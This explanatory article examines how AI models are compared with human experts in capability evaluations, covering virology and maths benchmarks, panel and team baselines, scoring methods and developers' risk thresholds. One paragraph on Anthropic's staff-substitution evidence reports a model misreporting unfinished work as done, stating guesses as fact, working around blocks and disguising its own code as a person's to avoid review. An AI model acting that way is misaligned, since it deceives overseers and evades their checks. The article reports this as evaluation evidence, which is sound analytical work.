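# Human baselines above the level of a single expert: teams, longer time budgets and top performers

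## What is a human baseline, and why is one expert no longer enough?

A human baseline is the measured performance of people, called baseliners, whom researchers recruit to attempt the same tasks as an AI model. It makes the model's raw score interpretable. Suppose a model answers 44% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. That score could be poor or impressive, depending on how hard the questions are. If working scientists average 22% on the same questions, the model answers more questions of this kind correctly than a typical scientist does.

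Researchers who study benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) say a good benchmark needs a human score. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if its makers report how well people did and how they measured it. They should also state whether those people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, also requires disclosure of any difference between the test people took and the one the model took. Developers who have no baseline should explain why and give readers another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert opinion on what a given score would mean.

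Baselines matter most in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would make serious harm possible, such as helping to build a weapon. A speaker from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds many of these evaluations, explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each one tests a specific capability, and that a suite of them covers what a single route of attack would require. A high score on one of these tests is a bad sign, but it doesn't show how serious the risk is, so evaluators usually estimate that by comparing the model with people. Developers also define many of their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised more safeguards, in terms of human expertise.

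A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer separate them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. A human baseline can stop being useful much earlier, while models still score well below the test's maximum.

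### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the clearest example. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Much of the knowledge required is not in textbooks, and people learn it from colleagues in the laboratory. According to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC released their results in April 2025.

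To produce the questions for *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years), some by email and some at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 contain an image. The test leaves out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

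For the baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to declare their areas of expertise and gave each a matching subset of questions, so nobody was scored on questions outside their field. The virologists also had internet access, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They averaged 22.1% on these subsets. SecureBio did not state in its own account how many virologists took the baseline test; the figure of 68 refers to the people who wrote questions.

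That average looks low for specialists working in their own areas, partly because of how the tests are marked. SecureBio explained in a later evaluation that its knowledge tests ask people either to write a free answer, which graders check against a rubric, or to select every correct statement from a list. The second format is hard to get right by guessing. The answer key also lowers scores, because it records how a few virologists agreed each problem should be solved, and a specialist working alone often gives a different answer.

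SecureBio ranked each model by the share of virologists it outscored, comparing it with each virologist only on the questions that person had received. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already passed the median expert, so the single-expert baseline was out of date more than a year before SecureBio published it. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025.

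Scores kept rising in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 57.4%, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. That same month, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

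| Model | Results reported | VCT score | Share of experts outscored | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert, own field | April 2025 | 22.1% | – | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 48.3% | not reported | Anthropic |
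| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | all | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | not reported | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% | all | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | not reported | Anthropic |

SecureBio and Anthropic run the test with different set-ups, so a gap of a few points between a GPT model and a Claude model isn't enough to rank them. Still, every score in the table is far above 22%.

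### What a score above the average leaves open

A percentile rank stops showing improvement once a model outscores every expert in the comparison. When o3 outscored 94% of virologists, a better model could still show its improvement by beating the rest. GPT-5.5 outscored them all, so any stronger model will get the same rank. Harder questions have not solved this problem. SecureBio built World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions, around knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it in SecureBio's tests, above every expert who took it. Individual experts' results can also be weak evidence, because many baseliners answer only part of a test. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with the experts on World Class Biology, the one person who scored higher had answered just two questions in their field.

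A pass mark set at the average expert's score is no better, because it can give the same result for models almost two years apart. In September 2026, Anthropic still treated a VCT score as notable if it reached the baseliners' mean of 0.221. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have met that threshold in October 2024, and Mythos 5.1 meets it now.

In safety work, a score below the baseline is reassuring because a model that cannot match one virologist on these problems is unlikely to replace a virologist's advice. A score above the baseline removes that reassurance but does not establish that the model could replace the advice. Anthropic had this problem in April 2026 with a separate suite of AI research tasks, which it had used to rule out dangerous levels of ability. Mythos Preview passed the human-based thresholds on nearly all of the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show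 that the model was below those levels.

A model that scores 57% on a test where individual virologists average 22% does not necessarily outperform a whole institute of virologists, because the average doesn't show how much their correct answers overlap. Suppose ten virologists each solve 22% of the questions. If they all solve the same ones, the group covers 22%, and the model is far ahead. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves a given question is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, and the model is far behind what the group could reach, provided the group can recognise the right answer when one of its members has it. A real institute lies somewhere between these two cases, and only a test of several experts on the same questions can show where. Sending each question to the right specialist would not be enough to close the gap with the model, because the 22.1%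 already comes from people answering in their own specialties.

SecureBio's own explanation of the result also suggests comparing models with groups. The answer key records expert consensus, and SecureBio thinks models have absorbed this consensus from their training text, so that a user in effect consults a crowd of virologists. If so, a lone virologist was an odd choice of baseline. Laboratory practice suggests the same thing. The post's author, a virologist, recalled that he and his fellow doctoral students would show images from a failed experiment to several colleagues, who had between two and twenty years' experience of a technique, before deciding what to try next.

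Better baselines alone will not fix errors in the answer key. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, and the experts may not always be right. Nobody has established how high a perfect virologist would score. The latest results suggest that the VCT may be nearing its ceiling well short of 100%, because a software change was enough to reverse the order of the best models. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful.

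Meanwhile, developers want to compare their models with more than individual experts. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it aimed to find out whether a model's output was comparable to that of "a top-tier research team or specialized laboratory". An average over individual virologists is of little use for that comparison. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's judgement that they had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that the numbers keep rising and nobody has made clear which number would be high enough.

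### Three ways to raise the baseline

Evaluators can strengthen a human baseline by changing how many people take part, what resources they have, or who they are.

- **More people.** Several experts attempt the tasks, while the standard of expert and the working conditions stay the same.
- **More time and tools.** The same people get a longer time budget (the working time allowed on a task), better software or a full laboratory.
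- **Better people.** The number of people and their working conditions stay fixed, and evaluators recruit from the top of the field. This produces a top-percentile baseline, one set by the best performers in a defined group, for example the top tenth.

Each change tests a different explanation for a model's lead. Adding people shows whether the model leads only because it knows more than any one person. Giving experts more time shows how much of the lead comes from the model's speed. Recruiting top performers shows whether the average expert was a weak opponent. The 2025 results hinted at this, since o3 beat 94% of the virologists but a few matched or outscored it. Evaluators can combine the changes, but then they can't tell which one made the difference.

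A baseline that uses more than one expert can come from a panel or a team. On a panel, several experts attempt the same tasks separately and the evaluators combine their answers, so the score depends on the rule used to combine them. Panel members can't talk each other out of right answers or catch each other's mistakes. On a team, several experts work on a task together and submit one result. They can divide the work and correct one another, but they can also defer to the most confident member.

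The people behind the VCT saw the need for a group comparison before the results came out in April 2025. In March, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how a group of experts performs on the test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes the experts as "working together", as opposed to virologists working alone, which makes the comparison a team baseline. A panel baseline would give the same questions to several virologists working separately.

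## Which people should a test of dangerous capabilities compare a model with?

A team is harder to beat than a single virologist, but it isn't the right baseline for every danger. The right baseline depends on the threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what they currently lack. Evaluators learn most by comparing the model with whatever the attacker lacks.

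A lone novice, such as someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience, has no expert to consult, so evaluators need to know whether the model supplies what one expert would. A group that already has experts can get that advice from them, so the model matters only if it adds something to the team. A state can hire specialists in every relevant field, build laboratories and repeat failed experiments for years. A model would change what a state can do only if it outperformed a large, well-funded programme or did the programme's work much faster.

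A stronger baseline can therefore mislead. A model that loses to ten virologists working together could still be the best adviser a novice has ever had, because the novice has no virologist to ask. An evaluator who used only the team baseline would call the model safe without knowing how much it helps a novice.

Trained attackers are also a practical concern. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Leong (2026) added that state-backed research groups were among the users (*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

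### One score, three attackers

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where virologists average 22.1% in their own fields. This is alarming if the concern is novices, because the test consists of troubleshooting questions that a beginner would otherwise have to take to an experienced colleague. A beginner may still describe the problem badly or lack the manual skill to act on the answer, but can now get expert advice from a model.

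The same 56% doesn't show how much the model would help a group with several virologists. Its members may already be able to answer most of the questions the model gets right, in which case the model would mainly save them time. Or the model may solve the problems they are stuck on. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the model with a team, or comparing a team's performance before and after it gets the model.

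The score is almost no guide to how much a model would help a state programme. Such a programme has its own virologists and can settle a disputed answer by running the experiment, so a model could score 100% without giving it anything new. A model with a middling score might also design molecules better than anyone the programme employs, and a troubleshooting test wouldn't measure that ability.

Anthropic used the score in roughly this way. It listed the virology test as evidence about known weapons, where its concern is people with little training, and used other tests to decide about novel weapons. It treated Mythos 5 as dangerous when used by people with little training, but judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons.

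### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold can involve two groups that are easy to confuse, the people who would use the model and the people whose ability the model is compared with. Anthropic has also changed its thresholds often enough that the date of the wording matters.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. The threshold doesn't mention experts, and the implied comparison is with what the same people could do without the model.

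The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to Anthropic's notes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, the "small number" might be hundreds, and "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The team in this definition is the model's user, and the model is compared with a single, very rare specialist.

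Anthropic has changed this standard more than once. Its public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) records a threshold from March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to the third-party summary *CB Threat Models*, the wording was significant help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic replaced this wording on May 26, 2026, explaining that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

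In June, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The model did not meet the new threshold, because Anthropic also concluded that it could not replace most forms of world-class expertise. It is less clear whether the model would have met the old threshold, which required only significant help but set a higher bar for the damage. Under the current threshold, a model can add a good deal to a team of experts and still fall short because it cannot replace the specialist they lack.

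For AI research, Anthropic's threshold covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration looks likely.

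The doubling refers to output, not to each researcher's productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, one year has to deliver the gain of two normal years, or 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In July 2026 it added that a constant pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

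An early version of Anthropic's policy tested autonomy on tasks that take one expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 the company set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and it now compares models with the whole research staff.

Other developers mix the same kinds of reference. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High level for biology at meaningful help to novices in making known threats. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without people when connected to laboratory equipment. For AI research, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds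 critical capability levels. The biological level concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, and one of the levels for AI research is the ability to automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at comparable cost.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the developer compares it with | Size of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | The same people without the model | One person or a group |
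| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A world-leading specialist | One person |
| Anthropic, AI research (substitution) | Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers | Organisation |
| Anthropic, AI research (acceleration) | Anthropic | The earlier pace of AI progress | Organisation's output |
| OpenAI, biology, High (2025) | Novices | The same people with older tools | One person |
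| OpenAI, biology, Critical (2025) | An expert, or nobody | The expert without the model | One person |
| OpenAI, AI research, High (2025) | OpenAI's researchers | A mid-career engineer for each of them | One person, many times over |
| Google DeepMind, biology (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | The same actors without the model | One person or a group |
| Google DeepMind, AI research automation (2025) | Google | Any of its teams working on AI | Team |

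None of the biological thresholds in the table uses a state programme as its baseline. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. But Anthropic's list of biological evaluations includes no comparison with what such a state can already do.

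### Testing against teams and specialists

OpenAI built a team-level reference for AI research from problems its staff had already solved in the course of their work, so it didn't need to recruit baseliners. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model receives the code and the records of what happened, and has to diagnose the fault.

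A low score on this test is good evidence that the model can't yet do what the team did, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can replace the team. Before the model is given a problem, people have already noticed that something is wrong and gathered the relevant files, and those steps may have been much of the difficulty. The set is also small, so each problem is worth five percentage points, and it leaves out any faults the team never found.

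Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its automated research tasks can no longer rule out dangerous levels of ability, so its main evidence that its models cannot replace its staff is now the staff's experience of working with them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic backed this up with a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of these it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

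A company could hardly hand its research over to a system with these failings. But Anthropic published no matching count for its employees, so the figures don't show how far the model is below them. Anthropic also used Claude to find the errors, so it may have missed some. The company acknowledged the wider problem in February 2026, when it said that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, as then defined, required more subjective assessments than it would like.

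In biology, the closest thing to a test of substitution is an exercise that Anthropic runs with the Frontier Design Group. For Mythos 5, the organisers paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus, and independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross the novel-weapons threshold.

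When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, the order changed. Anthropic reported that the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With five or six teams, one strong or weak pair can reverse the result, so neither ranking is strong evidence by itself. A generalist team beat a specialist team both times, which is more persuasive.

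But every team had the model, so the exercise can show that generalists with a model come close to specialists with a model, but not that they match specialists without one. Anthropic tried to address this by asking graders how long the work would have taken without AI. In June the graders estimated 40 to 95 working days, averaging 72.5. They were guessing from finished plans, and no team attempted the task without the model to check their estimates.

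The November exercise was larger. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths each had 16 participants. Most said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. The highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. That estimate can't be compared with June's 72.5 because the task was different.

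Anthropic also asks specialists whether the model could stand in for someone like them. They rate its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. For Mythos 5.1, the biologists' median was 2. Two chemists put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic reported that no expert had yet rated any model at the world-leading level. The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their scores. They found that the model rarely had new ideas, settled on the same design however they prompted it, and made errors that only someone with expertise would catch. Those errors matter for the threshold because a team that needs a specialist to catch them can't use the model in place of one.

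The judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz accepted the biological result for Mythos 5.2 but still described the process as "a function of vibes", and he rejected Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. He pointed to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Whether that is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold depends on what METR compared today's pace with. If the comparison is with what the pace would be without AI, then under the policy as revised in July the speed-up does not count, however large it gets, unless overall progress also accelerates.

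### Measuring the harm directly

Tests should arguably drop the comparison with experts altogether, because society cares whether a model makes a catastrophe more likely, and comparing it with virologists doesn't measure that. An uplift trial comes closer. Some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. A model that makes novices much better at the task is dangerous even if every expert can beat it, while a model's score against experts hardly matters if novices do no better with its help.

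This is right in principle, and for novices it is the better test where someone can run it. But someone still has to choose which people to test, because a trial only measures how much the model helps people like its participants, such as students or PhD chemists. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 had seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with a comparison group of three, one unusually good or bad chemist could account for much of the difference.

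The trials are also expensive and slow. Anthropic says it may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, because running them takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to change its assessment. It released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November 2026, so a three-month trial that started with one release would have ended after the next.

The greatest obstacle is safety. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants write plans or work on a harmless substitute, such as protecting a crop. The result then depends on how well the substitute matches the real task. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work. The effect of a model on a state programme can't be measured directly at all, because no evaluator can recruit such a programme and split it into a group with the model and a group without it.

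## How is a panel's score counted, and how much does the method matter?

Evaluators can rarely measure harm directly, so they still need to compare models with groups of experts, and a panel is the simplest group to run. They can combine the panel members' separate answers into one score in several ways, and the choice can determine whether the model or the panel scores higher.

### Four scores from the same answers

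Suppose n experts each answer the same m questions. Let xᵢⱼ = 1 if expert i gets question j right, and 0 if not.

- The mean member score is (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ, the share of all the experts' answers that are right.
- The majority score is the share of questions for which Σᵢ xᵢⱼ > n/2, so that more than half of the experts are right.
- The best member's score is maxᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ], the highest individual result.
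- The any-solver score is (1/m) Σⱼ [maxᵢ xᵢⱼ], the share of questions that at least one expert gets right.

If five experts each have a 30% chance of answering any question correctly, and their successes are independent, the mean member score is 30%. All five fail on a question with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the any-solver score is about 83%. A strict majority requires at least three correct answers, which has probability 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 16%. A model that scored 50% would be well above the panel's mean and majority scores but well below its any-solver score.

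If the five experts succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, all four scores are 30%. Real panels fall in between, largely because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of solving each question in half the set and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. The mean is still 30%, but the any-solver score drops to 69% and the majority score rises to 25%.

| Score for five experts averaging 30% | Independent successes | Half the questions easier, half harder | Same successes and failures |
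|---|---|---|---|
| Mean member | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Strict majority | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Best member, on a very long test | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Any-solver | 83% | 69% | 30% |

The correlation between experts therefore matters as much as their individual ability. If five experts average 30%, their any-solver score could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

On a short test, the best member's score also depends a good deal on luck. If the five equally able experts took a 23-question test, the highest scorer would get about 41% on average. An evaluator can remove this luck by choosing the best member on one set of questions and scoring that person on another.

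Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why majority voting has a bad reputation on hard tests. In its basic form, the theorem assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters who vote independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if five voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Below one half, the effect reverses, and larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

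Specialists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a panel of them that needed a strict majority could easily score lower than one specialist alone. A panel can manage with fewer correct members on open-ended questions, because wrong answers tend to differ. If no two wrong answers matched, any answer given by two experts would be right, and the panel in the example would score 47% instead of 16%.

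A panel can vote without knowing the right answers, but evaluators need the answer key to compute an any-solver score. Without the key, the panel would have up to five different answers and might pick a wrong one, unless discussion helped its members choose. This matters less when a right answer is easy to recognize, as when someone breaks into a test computer. On a virology problem that takes weeks of laboratory work to check, the any-solver score is an upper limit on what the panel could achieve by choosing among its members' answers.

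### Pass@k, the any-solver score for models

If one model makes k attempts at each task, the any-solver formula gives its pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once. If the model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An even comparison matches the model's average single-attempt score with the mean member score, and its pass@5 with the any-solver score of five experts. Comparing pass@5 with the mean member score, or the single-attempt average with the any-solver score, gives one side more chances than the other.

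Even then, five attempts by one model may overlap more than the attempts of five people with different training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites some evidence that a model's pass@k rises only in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of points. Epoch ran GPT-5 on its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, 32 times and judged that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of models at the time.

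### Eight teams against one model

FrontierMath also has one of the best-documented group baselines. In 2025 it contained 300 problems, from upper-undergraduate exercises to questions that Fields Medalists find hard. Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which around 40 people, in eight teams of four or five, attempted 23 of them. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, lists the date as 30 March 2025 and the prize pool as $10,000.

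Participants needed to show exceptional ability, for instance with a PhD or a strong record in undergraduate competitions. They had 4.5 hours and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Epoch awarded prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three places and paid the other participants $150 each.

Epoch wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems to suit the participants. Seven were general problems that a good undergraduate could approach, and the other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because a participant had written it. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one point for each general problem, and an extra point for each subject in which they solved at least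 one problem. Epoch used these points to rank the teams, but used the number of problems solved for its comparison with the model.

The teams were weaker than Epoch had hoped. Most were about half undergraduates and half subject experts, and none had an expert for each of the four advanced subjects. Epoch therefore thought the average score probably slightly underestimated what a fully staffed team would achieve.

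| Competition result | Problems solved, of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium, one attempt | 5 | 22% |
| Highest-scoring team | 6 | 26% |
| At least one team | 8 | 35% |

OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on FrontierMath, beat the average team by 22% to 19%, a difference of less than one problem. Epoch treated the two as roughly equal. Each of the five problems the model solved was also solved by at least one team, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

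The teams mostly solved the same problems. If eight teams each solved 19% of the problems independently, together they would solve about 81%, but these eight solved 35%. That is eight problems, and on average more than half of the teams solved each one. The best team solved six, and the other seven teams added two more. Difficulty explains a good part of this overlap. Eight of the 23 problems in the set required no more than undergraduate background, and the teams together solved six of those but only two of the other 15.

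Epoch thought 35% was too generous a baseline, because it gave people something like a pass@8 while the model had one attempt. It estimated human performance on these problems at around 20–30%, between the two figures.

Epoch then estimated a baseline for all of FrontierMath, which has a different mix of difficulty from the competition. Research-level problems (Tier 3) made up 70% of the competition but 40% of FrontierMath. Graduate-level problems (Tier 2) made up 13% of the competition and 40% of FrontierMath, and the easiest tier made up 17% of the competition and 20% of FrontierMath. Epoch weighted the scores for each tier to match the full benchmark, which raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the any-solver score from 35% to 52%.

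Epoch doubted the adjustment because the same weighting gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, while the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their tiers. The sample was also so small that three Tier 2 problems represented 40% of the benchmark, which made each worth 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. Epoch still called 30–50% the most informative range for the human baseline, although that range depends on the same weighting. If the weighting inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%.

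In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The revised version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the 23 competition problems were typical, about ten of them had errors. Most of those would be among the 15 that no team solved, since a match between a team's answer and the answer key is some evidence that the key is right.

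FrontierMath no longer separates the best models from people, or from one another. After the competition, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The claim that AI has solved all of Tier 4 is also an any-solver count, because it pools every attempt by every model. By the same count, models had solved three of the original 50 problems at launch.

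Epoch has since moved to problems that no mathematician has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so the any-solver score of all mathematicians is zero by definition. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

### Questions that defeated the whole panel

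Researchers can also use a panel's failures to sort questions by difficulty. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) presents a test of 99 questions in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. A question might ask which organ a set of cells came from, or which gene the experimenters had switched off. The answers come from recorded or independently checked facts about the samples, so Anthropic can know the right answer even when no expert can solve the question. Each question's author also had to show that the data contain the signal needed to answer it.

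Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts, who worked from scratch. It classed a question as human-solvable if at least one expert got it right, which happened for 76 questions. For another 27, no expert got the right answer. After further checks, Anthropic removed four as malformed and classed the remaining 23 as human-difficult. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82.6% on the human-solvable questions and 29.6% on the human-difficult ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*.

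Anthropic concluded that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on a meaningful fraction of the difficult questions. This is true, but Anthropic selected those questions because the panel failed them, so the panel's score is zero and any new contestant who solves some of them will outperform it. In the worked example, five independent experts miss 17% of the questions, and a sixth expert of the same ability would solve 30% of those, about the same as Mythos Preview's score. If half of the questions are easier and half harder, as in the table's middle case, the sixth expert would solve only 12% of the questions the panel missed. A score of 30% could therefore mean that the model has abilities the panel lacks or that it is much like one more panel member, depending on how much the experts' successes overlap.

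The result also looks different when the two groups are combined. At least one expert solved 76 of the 99 questions (77%), and Mythos Preview averaged about 70% overall. The panel is ahead by this count, but it had up to five attempts at each question, while the model's figure is an average over single attempts. Comparing the panel's 77% with the model's pass@5 would be fairer.

Pass@5 would help the models most on the difficult questions, because they solve those less consistently. Anthropic ran each model five times on every question and had Mythos Preview analyse the results. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five attempts. On the difficult questions, that share fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share solved in four or five attempts fell from 75% to 22%. For Mythos Preview,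 it was 94% on the human-solvable questions. Anthropic reported the same drop in consistency on the difficult ones but gave no figure.

A question that a model solves once in five attempts counts as a fifth of a question in its average and a whole question in its pass@5. The average is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the model's answers, while pass@5 is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try many times and check the results. The human label has the same weakness as pass@5, since a question counts as human-solvable if just one of five experts solves it.

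### Why might nobody solve a question?

Anthropic says a whole panel may fail because the question is malformed, the data doesn't contain enough information to answer it, or people don't know enough. Flawed questions are common enough to take seriously. Anthropic found that four of the 27 unsolved questions were malformed, and Epoch corrected or removed a much larger share of FrontierMath.

The panel may also have been too small. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a question, two experts will both fail 49% of the time, while five will all fail 17% of the time. Anthropic had "up to" five experts try each question, so questions that fewer people tried were more likely to end up in the difficult group. The Decoder noted that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the questions in that group.

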